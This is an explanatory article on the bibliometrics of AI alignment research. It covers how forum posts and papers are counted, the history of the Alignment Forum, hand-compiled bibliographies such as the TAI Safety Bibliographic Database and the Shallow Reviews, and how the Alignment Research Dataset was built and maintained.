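# Bibliometric studies of AI alignment research across forum posts and papers

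## Where alignment research is published and what bibliometrics counts

Bibliometrics measures research by counting publications, authors, citations and topics. AI alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, without harmful side effects and under human oversight. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that funds such work, describes the field in roughly these terms in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The field is difficult to measure because its researchers publish much of their work as posts on web forums, and the databases that bibliometric studies usually use record such posts poorly or not at all.

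### The venues

Many alignment researchers post preprints, which are papers made public before or without peer review, on the open server arXiv. Some submit to machine-learning conferences such as NeurIPS, which matter more than journals in computer science. AI companies publish on their own web pages. In March 2026, for example, Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* carried work on finding failures of a language model's character and on automating safety training. Some researchers keep personal blogs. Researchers also post on three forums. LessWrong is a large open discussion site that also covers rationality and philosophy. The EA Forum is the effective altruism movement's equivalent. The Alignment Forum is a curated site for technical alignment research, run by the LessWrong team.

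The organisers of a planned journal reviewed most of these outlets in *An Alignment Journal* (2026) and concluded that none was the field's canonical destination. In their account, traditional journals are often unfamiliar with the alignment literature, and machine-learning conferences favour work on short-term capabilities and often reject work outside conventional computer science. Workshops don't offer formal publication. Preprints, company reports and forum posts reach readers quickly, but few get a deep expert review. The organisers were making the case for their own journal, so their criticisms warrant some caution, but it is undisputed that alignment research is scattered across many outlets.

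Where alignment research is published affects bibliometric counts because different kinds of work tend to appear in different venues. *The Case for a Journal of AI Alignment*, a proposal on the Alignment Forum, named two well-known theoretical works, *Logical Induction* and *Risks from Learned Optimization*, as hard to get into traditional venues. In the discussion under *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership*, a moderator of the forum said that research on the inner workings of neural networks gets into existing computer science journals much more easily than work on the theory of agents, and that the moderators had therefore missed much of the neural network research. If both are right, a count of conference papers will tend to understate theory, while a count of forum posts will tend to understate experimental machine learning.

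One participant in a LessWrong thread, *Review AI Alignment posts ...*, gave four reasons why alignment researchers avoid peer-reviewed venues: reviews are slow (four months is considered good), few reviewers know the subject, many reviewers put in little effort, and many alignment researchers never learned to write the kind of paper that conferences accept. This list is one person's view and is not based on a survey.

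### How the Alignment Forum began

The Alignment Forum's predecessor was a smaller site that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit working on the mathematical foundations of alignment, helped build. Many of that site's early users had previously written to a closed email group on decision theory or posted on LessWrong, according to *Welcome, new contributors* (2015). In its first months, anyone could read the site but only invited people could write on it, as MIRI announced in its opening post, *Welcome!*. The site launched publicly on 18 March 2015 with MIRI's *Introducing Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum* (2015).

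According to the announcement *New forum for MIRI research*, one reason MIRI kept the new site separate from LessWrong was that academics it sent to LessWrong wondered why the decision theory posts shared a site with polyamory, cryonics and Harry Potter. The moderators also treated general machine learning, general mathematical logic and existential risk as off-topic unless a post applied them directly to MIRI's research problems.

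By 2018 that scope had become too narrow. In *Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta* (July 2018), the LessWrong team explained that the old site was hard to maintain and hard for new researchers to join. Agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised agents, was also only one approach to alignment, and researchers with other approaches needed to be included. The team built a replacement on LessWrong's code and launched it on 29 October 2018. In *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum*, LessWrong's lead developer, Oliver Habryka (2018), said the new site would take over all the content of MIRI's forum. The team had also copied in some LessWrong posts during the beta. The Forum's archive therefore contains posts older than the Forum, and anyone who plots its output by year has to decide how to treat them.

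### Who may post, and how the Forum relates to LessWrong

The Forum's team reported in *Welcome & FAQ!* (2021) that several hundred researchers had contributed about 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments in the Forum's first three years. Only 50 to 100 people were members. Members can post and comment without review, and they can promote anyone's LessWrong post or comment to the Forum, though a few members do nearly all the promoting. The moderator who answered the complaint about membership compared members to curators and said that most people with posts on the Forum are not members.

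Since August 2021, non-members have been able to submit work directly to the Alignment Forum. A submitted post appears on LessWrong immediately, and the administrators decide within three days whether to publish it on the Forum as well. If they reject it, they give at least a one-sentence explanation.

Everything on the Alignment Forum is also on LessWrong because the two sites share a database, but not everything on LessWrong is on the Forum. A study that adds the Forum's posts to LessWrong's alignment posts will count the Forum's twice unless it removes the duplicates. A third site, GreaterWrong, also shows the same posts under different addresses. Each post has a karma score based on readers' votes. LessWrong displays one score that combines votes from both sites and another that reflects the Forum's own voters, while the Forum displays only the second. A study that keeps posts "above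 50 karma" therefore has to state which score it used.

Anyone who treats the Forum's posts as the field's literature relies on the judgement of a handful of curators. The researcher who complained had co-written a review of interpretability research, which studies the internal workings of neural networks. The review appeared on the Forum, but the researcher could not reply to comments there, which the moderator attributed to a software bug. The moderator also said that the team had considered the researcher for membership and decided against it, and acknowledged that the team might have a blind spot around that line of work. This single case does not show how large the gap was.

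### Why the founders chose a forum

The founders regarded alignment as pre-paradigmatic, meaning that researchers had not yet agreed on basic methods or even on how difficult the problem is. They therefore saw better communication among researchers as one of the most useful things anyone could provide. The team wrote in *Welcome & FAQ!* that journals and conferences might once have been the best way to provide it, but that a well-designed forum offers immediate publication, ratings from many readers and easy sharing by link. A single site would also help newcomers enter the field and serve as its archive.

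The Forum restricted membership by design. According to the moderator, the researchers whom the team consulted agreed almost unanimously that they would not take part in an open forum, because they expected low quality. Earlier alignment forums had usually failed to gather enough regular users, and the link to LessWrong solved that problem by providing an existing audience. The link also made rejection less of a loss, since a post that the Forum declines has still found readers on LessWrong, whereas an author who spends dozens of hours on a journal submission may get nothing for it.

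Critics doubted that the forum could do a journal's work. *The Case for a Journal of AI Alignment* argued that Forum posts rarely receive feedback as deep as peer review, and that the serious criticism happens in private shared documents that other readers never see. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, wrote in the later LessWrong thread that comments on the two forums do not engage very well with a post's details, and that he gave much of his own feedback to authors privately. He also doubted that formal review of forum posts would help, because he did not expect reviewers to catch what the authors had missed.

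Others defended the existing arrangement. One person who replied to the journal proposal pointed out that arXiv papers and conference talks let researchers build on each other's work quickly, while journal articles are often a year or more out of date when published. The founders seem right about speed. Their claim that readers' votes are a form of peer review is much weaker, and a bibliometric study has little reason to treat high karma as equivalent to conference acceptance.

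### The basic measures

A publication count is the number of documents in a corpus, the set of documents that a study collects. Analysts usually break the count down by year, author or institution. When a document has *k* authors, analysts may give each author full credit or 1/*k* of the credit.

A document's citation count is the number of other documents in a database whose references include it. A citation counts only if the database has records for both the citing and the cited document. If ten forum posts cite an arXiv paper and the database contains no forum posts, the paper's citation count excludes those ten citations.

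Co-authorship analysis builds a network that links any two authors who have written a document together. The network shows research groups and the people who connect them. A post with only one listed author adds no links, even if many colleagues commented on the draft.

A topic share is the number of documents on a topic divided by the number in the whole corpus. It can change when the analyst widens or narrows the rest of the corpus, even if the work on that topic stays the same.

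### Three choices behind every count

Before any of these figures exists, the analyst has settled on an inclusion rule, a unit and a database.

The inclusion rule decides whether a document enters the corpus. It could be "peer-reviewed papers on alignment" or "everything on the Alignment Forum". The second rule admits much that would never have been a paper, because the Forum's team welcomes any thought that a researcher would raise at a workshop or with a colleague in the lab. When the team asked 34 early users to rate what they wanted to read on a scale from 1 to 5, new theoretical research scored 4.4, new machine-learning research 4.2, and informal discussion of methods and background assumptions 4.1.

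The unit a bibliometric study counts may be a document, a series of documents, or a piece of work in all its versions. The database determines which documents the analyst can find. The Alignment Research Dataset, for example, holds both forum posts and papers, while general citation databases hold mostly papers.

An invented example shows how much the treatment of posts can matter by itself. Suppose a small field has produced ten documents, six forum posts and four arXiv papers. One post, on decision theory, was later rewritten as one of the papers. Two posts on interpretability were combined into another paper. The other three posts, all on decision theory, never became papers, and the other two papers, on different subjects, were never posts.

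| Treatment of posts | Size of the field | Share on decision theory |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 4 | 1 of 4 (25%) |
| Count each as a paper | 10 | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| Merge them with their later arXiv versions | 7 | 4 of 7 (57%) |

Trends are just as sensitive to how documents are counted. If all the posts date from one year and all the papers from the next, the number of papers rises from zero to four, while the total number of documents falls from six to four. If versions of the same work are merged, the number of works falls from five to two when each is dated by its first appearance, but rises from three to four when each is dated by its latest version.

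### Posts and papers as units

Counting each post as a paper assumes that both take similar amounts of work, but often they don't. During the Forum's beta, readers asked why so many posts had appeared at once. Participants in a MIRI summer programme had spent a day writing up and publishing their ideas, in posts that ranged from long explorations to short technical notes. The organisers had not expected so many, since the same exercise had produced about two the year before. In a yearly count of posts, that one day of writing would look like a surge in research.

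Long works published as a series of posts can also inflate a count. The Forum launched with *Embedded Agency* and other introductory sequences (series of linked posts), releasing about one post a day from them. An analyst who counts each post separately would record many publications where a reader might see one long essay. A count of posts also misses any substantive work in comments, which members may promote just as they promote posts.

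One idea may also appear in several places. A contributor to the beta discussion asked for better formatting tools because parts of these essays would eventually go into papers. Computer scientists already tend to publish the same work as a preprint, then at a conference, then in a journal. A forum post adds an earlier stage, and the new Alignment Journal will add a later one. *The Alignment Journal* (2026) requires a public preprint for every submission and allows expanded versions of earlier conference or workshop papers if they substantially extend the results.

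Merging versions is the natural remedy, but it takes judgement. Titles change, co-authors join, and one post may feed two papers. Authors can also edit a post after publication or withdraw it to a draft, so an analyst may not be comparing the paper with the text that readers first saw. The journal's editors make a similar judgement when they decide whether an expanded paper is a fresh contribution. New theoretical results or an entirely new application may make it one, but extra background or proofs left out of the conference version do not. A bibliometric study could borrow that test, but applying it would require reading both versions of every work.

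## Bibliographies compiled by hand

Someone who compiles a bibliography by hand can judge each work before including it. Between 2016 and 2025, several people compiled such bibliographies of alignment research, listing forum posts alongside papers. Most of them mainly wanted to help donors or new researchers navigate the field, and measuring it was a secondary aim.

### The TAI Safety Bibliographic Database

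The *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* (2020), by Jess Riedel and Angelica Deibel, is the most explicit of these bibliographies about its method. TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society profoundly. Riedel and Deibel wanted to help donors assess safety organisations by their research output and to give others a base for later projects, such as a regularly updated review of the field.

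The database is a library in Zotero, a reference manager, and the compilers also released it as spreadsheets. They divided the items into two subject areas. Technical safety concerns the design and understanding of AI systems, and includes alignment and decision theory. Meta safety covers forecasting, governance and policy. Each item also has a type, such as journal article, conference paper, manuscript or thesis. Forum posts fall under "web content", along with blog posts, wikis and press releases.

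Riedel and Deibel tried to be nearly complete only for traditionally formatted research from 2016 to 2020 by 17 organisations with at least a partial focus on safety. These included DeepMind, OpenAI, MIRI, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford. Their bibliography contained about 360 such items, plus about 570 others that were older, came from other organisations or were web content.

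They found most items by emailing the organisations, almost all of which replied, and by searching existing reviews and reading lists. They kept rejected and borderline items in the library under separate tags, so readers can check their decisions about what to include.

In the comments, one of the compilers counted 358 web items in the database. Of these, 161 were forum posts (106 from the Alignment Forum, 38 from LessWrong and 17 from the EA Forum), or about a sixth of the roughly 930 items in the database. The compilers had not tried to cover forum posts fully, and the charts of output and citations excluded them.

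### Motivation and notability

Riedel and Deibel included a work only if it offered something of substance on how to get good outcomes from TAI and was motivated by that problem. They excluded papers that would probably have been written without any concern about TAI. They knew that judging motivation was subjective, but they saw problems with simpler rules. Requiring papers to mention TAI would have penalised researchers who avoid the subject for the sake of appearances. If they had admitted everything relevant to safety, the database would have included far too much, including every paper on adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to fool a model).

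The work also had to address other researchers, which ruled out popular books and articles. The quality bar for papers was very low, and any paper that arXiv had accepted met it, even without peer review. Web posts also had to have reached some threshold of notability in the community, which the compilers admitted was "inevitably subjective". They could not document every blog post about TAI safety, but they wanted to include influential posts that had never been formally published.

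Holding posts to a stricter standard than papers made sense for a reading list, but it skews any count of the entries, because an obscure preprint could enter the database while an equally obscure post could not. The database's ratio of posts to papers is therefore a poor measure of how much researchers wrote in each form.

### Dividing credit between organisations

Since donors give to organisations, Riedel and Deibel had to decide what to do with work that several organisations had supported. They linked a paper to an organisation if an author listed it as an affiliation or if the paper acknowledged its funding. They then divided the credit equally, applying the 1/*k* rule for co-authors to organisations instead. If *mᵢ* organisations share paper *i*, which has *cᵢ* citations, each of them receives

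1/*mᵢ* of a paper and *cᵢ*/*mᵢ* citations.

An organisation's score is the sum of these amounts over all its papers. If three organisations share a paper with 30 citations, each gets a third of a paper and 10 citations. With full credit, each would get one paper and 30 citations, so together they would seem to have produced three papers with 90 citations.

Fractional credit prevents this double counting, but it assumes that each organisation contributed equally. The compilers thought this unlikely for any given paper but had no practical way to do better. The division of credit also depends on which organisations are on the list. Under the rule as written, a paper with one author at DeepMind and four at universities outside the 17 would count entirely for DeepMind.

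Some organisations' scores were misleading for other reasons. MIRI had stopped publishing its research by default, so its only 2020 papers in the database had first appeared as preprints years earlier. AI Impacts, a research group, put much of its work on a blog and a wiki, but the database included only its featured articles. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative did not require researchers to acknowledge its help, and the papers linked to it showed only part of its impact.

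The compilers took the citation counts from Google Scholar with a Zotero plug-in and corrected them by hand where the plug-in failed. Riedel and Deibel warned that citations measure at best how much people discuss a paper. They also noted that papers on the edge of TAI safety, such as those related to autonomous vehicles, have wider audiences and can dominate a ranking.

### The apparent fall in 2020

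When the compilers plotted papers by year, technical safety research by the safety organisations seemed to have dropped sharply in 2020. The drop appeared at each of the largest contributors (CHAI, FHI, DeepMind and OpenAI), but not in meta safety research. The size and even the direction of the change depended on what the compilers included.

| Technical safety works counted | 2019 | 2020 | Change |
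|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional papers, safety organisations | 73 | 50 | −32% |
| Traditional papers, all organisations | 92 | 82 | −11% |
| With web content included | 125 | 161 | +29% |

Subtracting the first row from the second shows that papers from outside the safety organisations rose from 19 to 32, which offset more than half of the fall. If the totals in the last row cover all organisations, web items rose from 33 to 79 and account for the whole increase in that row. Riedel and Deibel had collected this material least systematically. They called their inclusion of blog posts "very haphazard" and added that a typical post is a smaller unit of research than a typical paper.

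The compilers considered several explanations without settling on one:

- The pandemic may have reduced research or publication. Most of the fall was in conference papers, which fits, but the number of conference papers on meta safety went up.
- The database may have lacked many papers from 2020. Organisations learn of their researchers' new papers late, and a review article can only list work that came before it. Riedel and Deibel thought this effect might be large, but it should have reduced the count of meta safety papers too.
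- Research may really have moved towards meta safety, towards blog posts, or towards people outside the safety organisations. They did not think their data provided strong evidence for any of these shifts.

Their dating convention made the fall harder to explain. They dated a preprint by its first appearance, but changed the date once a journal or conference published it. Levinstein and Soares's *Cheating Death in Damascus*, available since at least 2017, therefore counted as a 2020 paper. Such changes moved papers from earlier years into the latest one, which should have raised the count for 2020. However, the post went up in December, so it may have missed papers from the end of the year.

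Chance could account for some of the difference. If papers appeared independently at a steady rate, two yearly counts would typically differ by about the square root of their sum. For 92 and 82 papers that is about 13, so chance alone could explain the fall of 10. For 73 and 50 it is about 11, and the fall of 23 is roughly twice that. Papers don't appear independently, since one research group may finish several for the same conference deadline, so the real variation is probably larger. The evidence for a decline in technical safety research was therefore weak even without considering the missing papers. Riedel and Deibel said the puzzle had lowered their confidence in the dataset, and they decided not to chart the output of single organisations over time.

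### Whose work counted

The sharpest criticism came from a commenter called Jacob, apparently the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, in the EA Forum discussion of the *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*. He pointed to two 2019 papers on making image classifiers robust, both with Dan Hendrycks as first author. The database included *AugMix*, which had co-authors at DeepMind, but omitted the paper on common corruptions and perturbations, which had none. The omitted paper had about four times as many citations, enough to put it at the top of the 2019 list by a wide margin. Jacob thought such omissions hurt junior PhD students most.

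Riedel agreed that the database favoured safety organisations and that this was unfair to unaffiliated researchers. He denied that it favoured large organisations, saying that small ones were more likely to answer his emails. He added the missing papers but expected to remove them at the next review, because he thought someone would have written them even if nobody had worried about TAI. Jacob replied that most of the CHAI and DeepMind papers in the database would fail the same test, and that some of DeepMind's were follow-ups to the work Riedel proposed to drop. Riedel said he would drop most of those too.

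That answer eased Jacob's worry about younger researchers, but he still objected to motivation as a criterion. He argued that a compiler who has to judge motives may end up relying on an organisation's branding. He imagined a small group at MIRI working on verification, which means proving mathematically that a neural network will behave within set limits. The group's papers would probably enter the database even if they had little success in academia, while early university papers that had made verification a productive line of research might be left out. Riedel granted that a MIRI paper would spell out its connection to TAI, making the connection easier for a non-expert to see and perhaps to overestimate. He concluded that the hypothetical MIRI papers should be left out too.

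Riedel also explained that he used "motivation" to mean that the topic was unusually likely to lead to results on TAI safety, not to refer to an author's private reasons. This makes the rule depend less on an author's psychology, but applying it requires more technical knowledge.

Jacob then suggested admitting early papers that had opened up important lines of work, even if their link to TAI was less direct. Riedel liked the idea but could not carry it out. He said that, as a layman, he could not tell from the abstracts that the verification papers were notable, and that a raw citation count would not help unless the citations came from TAI safety papers. Following citation trails and searching researchers' home pages had turned up too few new papers per hour. He described the database as "a personal side project, not my day job".

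Jacob's objection matters a great deal to someone who wants to know how large the field is or who its leading authors are, because independent researchers are missing from the database. Their absence makes little difference to a donor comparing CHAI with MIRI. Riedel's remedy of removing every organisation's doubtful papers would treat authors more equally, but it would also leave out work that some alignment researchers value.

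Riedel and Deibel required posts to be notable, although Riedel admitted that he could not judge the notability of papers. Votes and comments give some indication of what a forum's readers consider important, but the compilers did not state a threshold for either.

### Larks's annual reviews

One of the compilers' sources was the annual literature review by the pseudonymous author Larks. From 2016 to 2021, Larks reviewed each year's research for donors, organisation by organisation, and compared each one's output with its budget. He likened his role to that of a securities analyst. He gave most works a short summary, an opinion and a topic tag such as "Interpretability" or "AgentFoundations".

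Larks treated posts the same way as papers. The CHAI section of his 2021 review includes, alongside conference papers, Andrew Critch's forum post on how competition among AI systems could end in disaster. Larks wrote more about the post than about most of the papers, partly because he disagreed with it.

Because he read the posts, Larks also noticed when a paper and a post described the same research differently. In the same review he discussed a paper by Cohen and colleagues on a system that learns by imitating a teacher. According to the Alignment Forum post about it, the work concerned mesa-optimisers, trained systems that pursue goals of their own. The paper never used the term, and Larks suggested that its reviewers might be the reason. A compiler who judged the paper's motivation from its text alone could easily have missed the connection.

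The number of entries in these reviews is a poor measure of output. Larks explained that he could cover only a sample of CHAI's work because it produced so much, whereas he would have covered all the work of a small organisation that had written a single report. He also conceded that he had failed to make charity selection a science and had weighed organisations' productivity against their resources subjectively. Readers valued the reviews partly for those judgements. In *Reflections on Larks' 2020 AI alignment literature review*, one reader described drawing coherent theses from a year's research as much harder than summarising it.

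### The Shallow Reviews

A different team took up the annual survey two years later with *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety* (2023). It says that, unlike "the late Larks reviews", it does not mainly aim to direct donations. It arranges the field by research agenda, a line of work that may span several papers and organisations, and warns that its categories overlap substantially.

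The third edition, Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, covers the year to 30 November 2025. The team gathered every arXiv paper that matched a few search terms, all Alignment Forum posts, LessWrong posts about AI, and a year's worth of Twitter. This produced more than 2,000 links to papers, posts and organisations. They kept about 700 according to the notes on method, but 800 according to the introduction. They spent about two hours on each entry.

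The review gives the number of "outputs" for each agenda, counting a blog post the same as a paper. Attempts to provoke bad behaviour from current models have 57 outputs. Sparse coding, a method of breaking a network's internal activity into interpretable concepts, has 44, and agent foundations has 10. The review's website, *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, labels these counts "papers", so a reader who starts there could easily think they include only academic papers.

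Adding up the counts would not give the size of the field, because the authors allow the same work to appear under more than one agenda. The counts are also not a reliable measure of which agendas are the most active. The authors tried to include early and hard-to-explain work, but said that they mostly captured work that could already be written up as a paper. Including posts in a survey therefore does not by itself correct a preference for paper-like research. The low count for agent foundations may reflect that preference as well as the amount of work done.

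The 2025 edition also contained a new kind of error. A commenter from AE Studio, a company whose research appears in the review, reported that the three outputs listed for its agenda had correct links but invented titles. A critique listed beside them did not seem to exist, and its address looked like a placeholder generated by a language model. When another reader asked how much AI assistance had gone into the post, the authors replied that they had written the review entirely themselves and had documented how they used language models. Anyone who reuses the list should check each title against its link.

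### Expertise and upkeep

Selection by hand is most useful where automatic measures fail. Forum posts collect no citations on Google Scholar, as one of the database's compilers pointed out. A citation ranking therefore can't identify the influential ones, but someone who follows the field can. In a draft entry for his *Alignment Newsletter*, Rohin Shah recommended Riedel and Deibel's analysis to readers who wanted a sense of the people and organisations in technical safety. Another reader thanked them for lists of papers that the reader would probably have missed.

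People who compile bibliographies by hand are not always experts. Riedel called himself a layman, and the 2025 *Shallow review* says its writers were not specialists in almost any of what it covered, although they consulted many researchers who were. Such lists may depend heavily on who advised the compilers and which earlier reading lists they used. If two people independently applied the same selection rule to a sample of posts, comparing their choices would show how much the results depend on the compiler.

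Upkeep has been the more persistent difficulty. Riedel and Deibel suggested that a graduate student might maintain and expand the database for a year as a side project, and said they would put in more effort if people found it useful. *AI Safety Papers*, a web app announced in August 2021, was built on the database, and the Alignment Research Dataset later used it as a seed list. Even so, a reader eventually asked whether an update could be expected or whether the project had been set aside.

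Larks stopped after the 2021 edition. He later recalled that the reviews had become a huge amount of "somewhat painful work", and that he had never known how many people they helped. The reviews received a lot of karma, but so did posts that took much less effort. The *Shallow review* team has considered replacing its annual edition with a continuously updated one, which would include new research sooner but would mean the team's work was never finished.

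Language models offer one way to reduce the labour of compiling a bibliography. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* used Anthropic's model to build a database of papers, although one reader complained that its category for adversarial robustness was too broad. The first version did not include forum posts. Plans to add them were still being worked out, with the Alignment Research Dataset as a starting point.

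## How the Alignment Research Dataset was built and maintained

In June 2022, Jan Kirchner, Logan Smith, Jacques Thibodeau, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds released a dataset they had collected at the AI Safety Camp, a programme in which small teams try out safety research. It contained the full text of forum posts and papers, which is needed to study what the works discuss. *Understanding AI alignment research* (Kirchner, Smith and colleagues, 2022) criticised earlier catalogues for leaving out relevant sources, falling out of date and not offering their data in a form that programs could easily read.

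### What the first version contained

The 2022 release held about 53.5 million words. The counts in the team's source table add up to about 41,600 documents, and the rules for including them varied widely.

| Source | Documents | What the team included |
|---|---|---|
| LessWrong | 28,252 | Every post except events |
| arXiv, AI section | 4,621 | Papers that scored highly on a classifier |
| Alignment Forum | 2,138 | Every post except events |
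| arXiv, cited papers | 1,679 | Papers cited by the hand-selected ones |
| Blogs and personal sites | 1,326 | All articles from 14 sites the team chose |
| arXiv, quantum physics | 1,000 | An arbitrary sample, for comparison |
| arXiv, hand-selected | 707 | Papers the team judged to be about alignment |
| Wikis | 582 | Entries from three wikis |
| Transcripts | 494 | Talks and interviews the team chose |
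| Newsletter | 420 | Summaries from the *Alignment Newsletter* |
| Reports | 372 | PDF-only works and articles from the journal *Distill* |
| Books | 23 | Publicly available books |

More than two-thirds of the documents are LessWrong posts, which the team used only as a comparison group for the alignment research. (The text of the paper gives 28,259, seven more than the table.) The quantum physics papers and the cited papers were also there for comparison. Excluding these three groups leaves about 10,700 documents, and also excluding the papers that the classifier added leaves about 6,100. Counting every document in the dataset as alignment research therefore gives a figure almost seven times too large.

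For their analysis, the team used only Alignment Forum posts and arXiv papers. These were the two largest sources that did not overlap, and their consistent structure suited automated analysis. The team acknowledged that this choice might exclude some lines of research, but thought a strong bias unlikely because many blog posts and reports are cross-posted or announced on the Forum. One team member had started collecting Paul Christiano's blogs but stopped halfway after realising the posts were already there. The argument is stronger for cross-posts, which contain the whole text, than for announcements, which may cover little of a long report.

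### How the team collected the texts

The team took the forum posts from GreaterWrong, excluding posts with the "event" tag, which people use to organise meetups. They described no minimum length or karma score. They analysed a copy made on 21 March 2022 but published one made on 4 June, so anyone who repeats the analysis with the published data will start with a slightly different set of posts. Both copies cover only part of 2022, so a chart by year would understate that year's output unless the analyst adjusted for the missing months.

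For arXiv papers, the team began with Riedel and Deibel's bibliography. They added papers from Larks's 2021 review, alignment researcher Victoria Krakovna's list of resources and the *Alignment Newsletter*, as well as others they found themselves. They then removed papers they judged not to be about alignment, and applied a strict standard because they wanted few irrelevant papers in the set. The documentation for the first release, *AI Alignment Research Dataset* (2022), includes an example of an arXiv record. The team had converted the paper's LaTeX source, the file used to typeset it, into plain text with simple formatting marks.

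Other sources needed more work:

- Reports available only as PDFs went through GROBID, a program that extracts structured text from academic documents. The team then cleaned the output.
- For recordings without a transcript, the team used a speech-to-text service and hired contractors to correct the formatting and spelling.
- They matched each newsletter summary with the article it described.
- They converted the books to plain text and downloaded the wiki entries with the wikis' own export tools.

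Each source needed its own code. The project's file listing, *alignment research dataset*, shows separate modules for arXiv papers, transcripts, wikis, forum posts and several kinds of blog. The records are therefore uneven, and the 2022 documentation warns users that fields differ by source, since a journal reference, for example, makes no sense for an audio transcript.

### What counted as alignment research

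The team relied on the Alignment Forum's curators to identify alignment research among forum posts. It counted posts on the Forum as alignment research and used posts that were only on LessWrong as the baseline. The baseline therefore includes some alignment posts that nobody has promoted to the Forum, so comparing the two groups will tend to understate how much alignment research differs from other writing on LessWrong.

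Kirchner and colleagues accepted every post on the Forum but screened the papers themselves, after the compilers of the earlier bibliographies had made their own selections. Riedel and Deibel did almost the reverse, accepting nearly any paper on the subject but requiring posts to be notable. Because Kirchner and colleagues also treated posts and papers differently, their ratio of three posts to every hand-selected paper is no better a guide to where researchers publish than Riedel and Deibel's. If the papers added by the classifier also count, the dataset has about five papers for every two posts.

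In the 2022 format, each arXiv record has fields that let an analyst separate the papers a person chose from the rest. One field marks papers the team labelled by hand as alignment research, and another gives the classifier's confidence score. A third records how many citation steps a paper is from the hand-selected set (0 for a selected paper, 1 for a paper that one of those cites, and so on).

Blogs have no such labels. The team decided which blogs were relevant and took all their articles. One of the largest blog sources is *Qualia Computing*, a site mainly about consciousness, with 278 articles. AI Impacts has 227. The *Distill* files also mix alignment research with other work. They include *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, but also *Why Momentum Really Works*, which explains a general technique for training models, and *Experiments in Handwriting with a Neural Network*. Neither of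 the last two would pass a test of motivation like Riedel and Deibel's.

The team also acknowledged that some important topics may have no public documents because researchers consider the information too dangerous to publish. Changing the rules for selecting public documents would not close this gap.

### The StampyAI version

Stampy, an AI safety education project associated with the video maker Rob Miles, later adopted the dataset. Volunteers maintain Stampy's own copy of the scraper, the program that collects the texts.

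Much of the interest in the dataset came from people building chatbots. In 2023, a LessWrong user offered $5,000 for a chatbot that could talk newcomers through common misunderstandings about alignment. In response, Lemoine, Lemoine and Lee built a tool, described in *Introducing AlignmentSearch*, that searched the dataset and used what it found to write a prompt for ChatGPT. They informally judged its answers to be much better than those ChatGPT gave without a special prompt. One reader suggested improving the search by leaving out posts with few upvotes.

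The Stampy team was working on a similar tool, which it presented in the slides *AI Safety + Alignment Q&A Chatbot* (2023). In December 2023, *AI Safety Chatbot* (markov, 2023) announced a prototype that built on AlignmentSearch. The program splits each document into short passages and stores an embedding for each passage, which is a list of numbers that represents its text. When a user asks a question, the program finds the passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's and gives them to a language model, which writes an answer with links to the sources. For this project, the Stampy team revised the dataset to favour quality over quantity and added a process that regularly fetches new articles.

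The README (documentation file) for the revised dataset, *AI Alignment Research Dataset*, gives a total of 14,271 documents, about a third as many as in 2022. The maintainers removed the ebooks, as their *Commit History* shows, and the README no longer lists *Qualia Computing*. The new sources include selected EA Forum posts, recommended readings from an introductory course on AI safety, OpenAI's research pages and the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic researchers publish work on interpretability. Users can also suggest individual documents. The maintainers still collect whole websites in the blog category, so some irrelevant articles remain.

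The most important change for bibliometrics is in how LessWrong posts were chosen. The 2022 team took every post except events, whereas the README describes the LessWrong and EA Forum collections only as "selected posts" and does not explain the selection. Leaving out weak posts may well improve a chatbot's answers, but an analyst who does not know how the maintainers chose the posts cannot tell whether a rise in their number means researchers wrote more or the maintainers accepted more. The 2022 version is less tidy but easier to interpret, because an analyst can apply a stated rule to the full set of posts.

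The README also warns that the LessWrong posts give too much weight to "doom and existential risk". The warning is for people who train language models on the data, but any topic count that included these posts would also overstate the share of existential risk.

### Upkeep and present state

The automatic updates did not keep the public copy current. In a 2026 LessWrong discussion, a maintainer said the copy on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets and AI models, was out of date. The maintainer recommended the scraper's code instead, though it also needed work. They said they were the main bottleneck and hoped to return to the project.

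Even when the updates were running, they did not reach every source at the same time. In one undated listing of StampyAI's *alignment-research-dataset*, the latest forum and arXiv files are about three months newer than the files for blogs and YouTube transcripts. An analyst comparing recent output across these sources might mistake this gap in collection for a halt in blog writing. Excluding everything after the latest date that all the sources cover avoids this error.

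The files have also become harder to load. The page for StampyAI's *AI Alignment Research Dataset* has no working preview because the dataset depends on a loading script, a small program that runs on the user's computer. In the forum thread *Dataset scripts are no longer supported*, users reported that version 4.0.0 of Hugging Face's software had dropped support for these scripts, so the loading command in the README will probably fail on recent versions. Users can install an older version or download the data files directly.

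The scraper does not collect comments, which is a more serious omission for research. The maintainer described collecting them as a major task still to do. One of the original authors had earlier extended the 2022 scraper to the EA Forum and released a file that included comments, but comments did not become a standard part of the dataset.

A corpus of LessWrong posts without comments leaves out more than half of the site's text, including any criticism readers made in the comments. A separate crawl of the whole site in May 2026 found 45,933 posts averaging 1,324 words and 906,338 comments averaging 106 words, or about 61 million words of posts and 96 million words of comments. Most of the comments have nothing to do with alignment, however, and many are brief replies.

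### What a joint corpus needs

An analyst can compare what documents discuss using only their full text. To count authors, works and citations, the analyst also needs to know which records refer to the same person or work, and which documents cite which. The dataset provides only part of this information.

Every document in the StampyAI version has a unique identifier, a web address and a field for a DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers register for articles. Forum posts normally have no DOI, but an analyst can instead use the code in a post's address, which is the same on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and GreaterWrong. This code is more reliable than the title, which the author can change. The recommended citation for the dataset in its README misspells McDonell's name and has the wrong arXiv number, so a program that matches references by number would not connect it to the paper.

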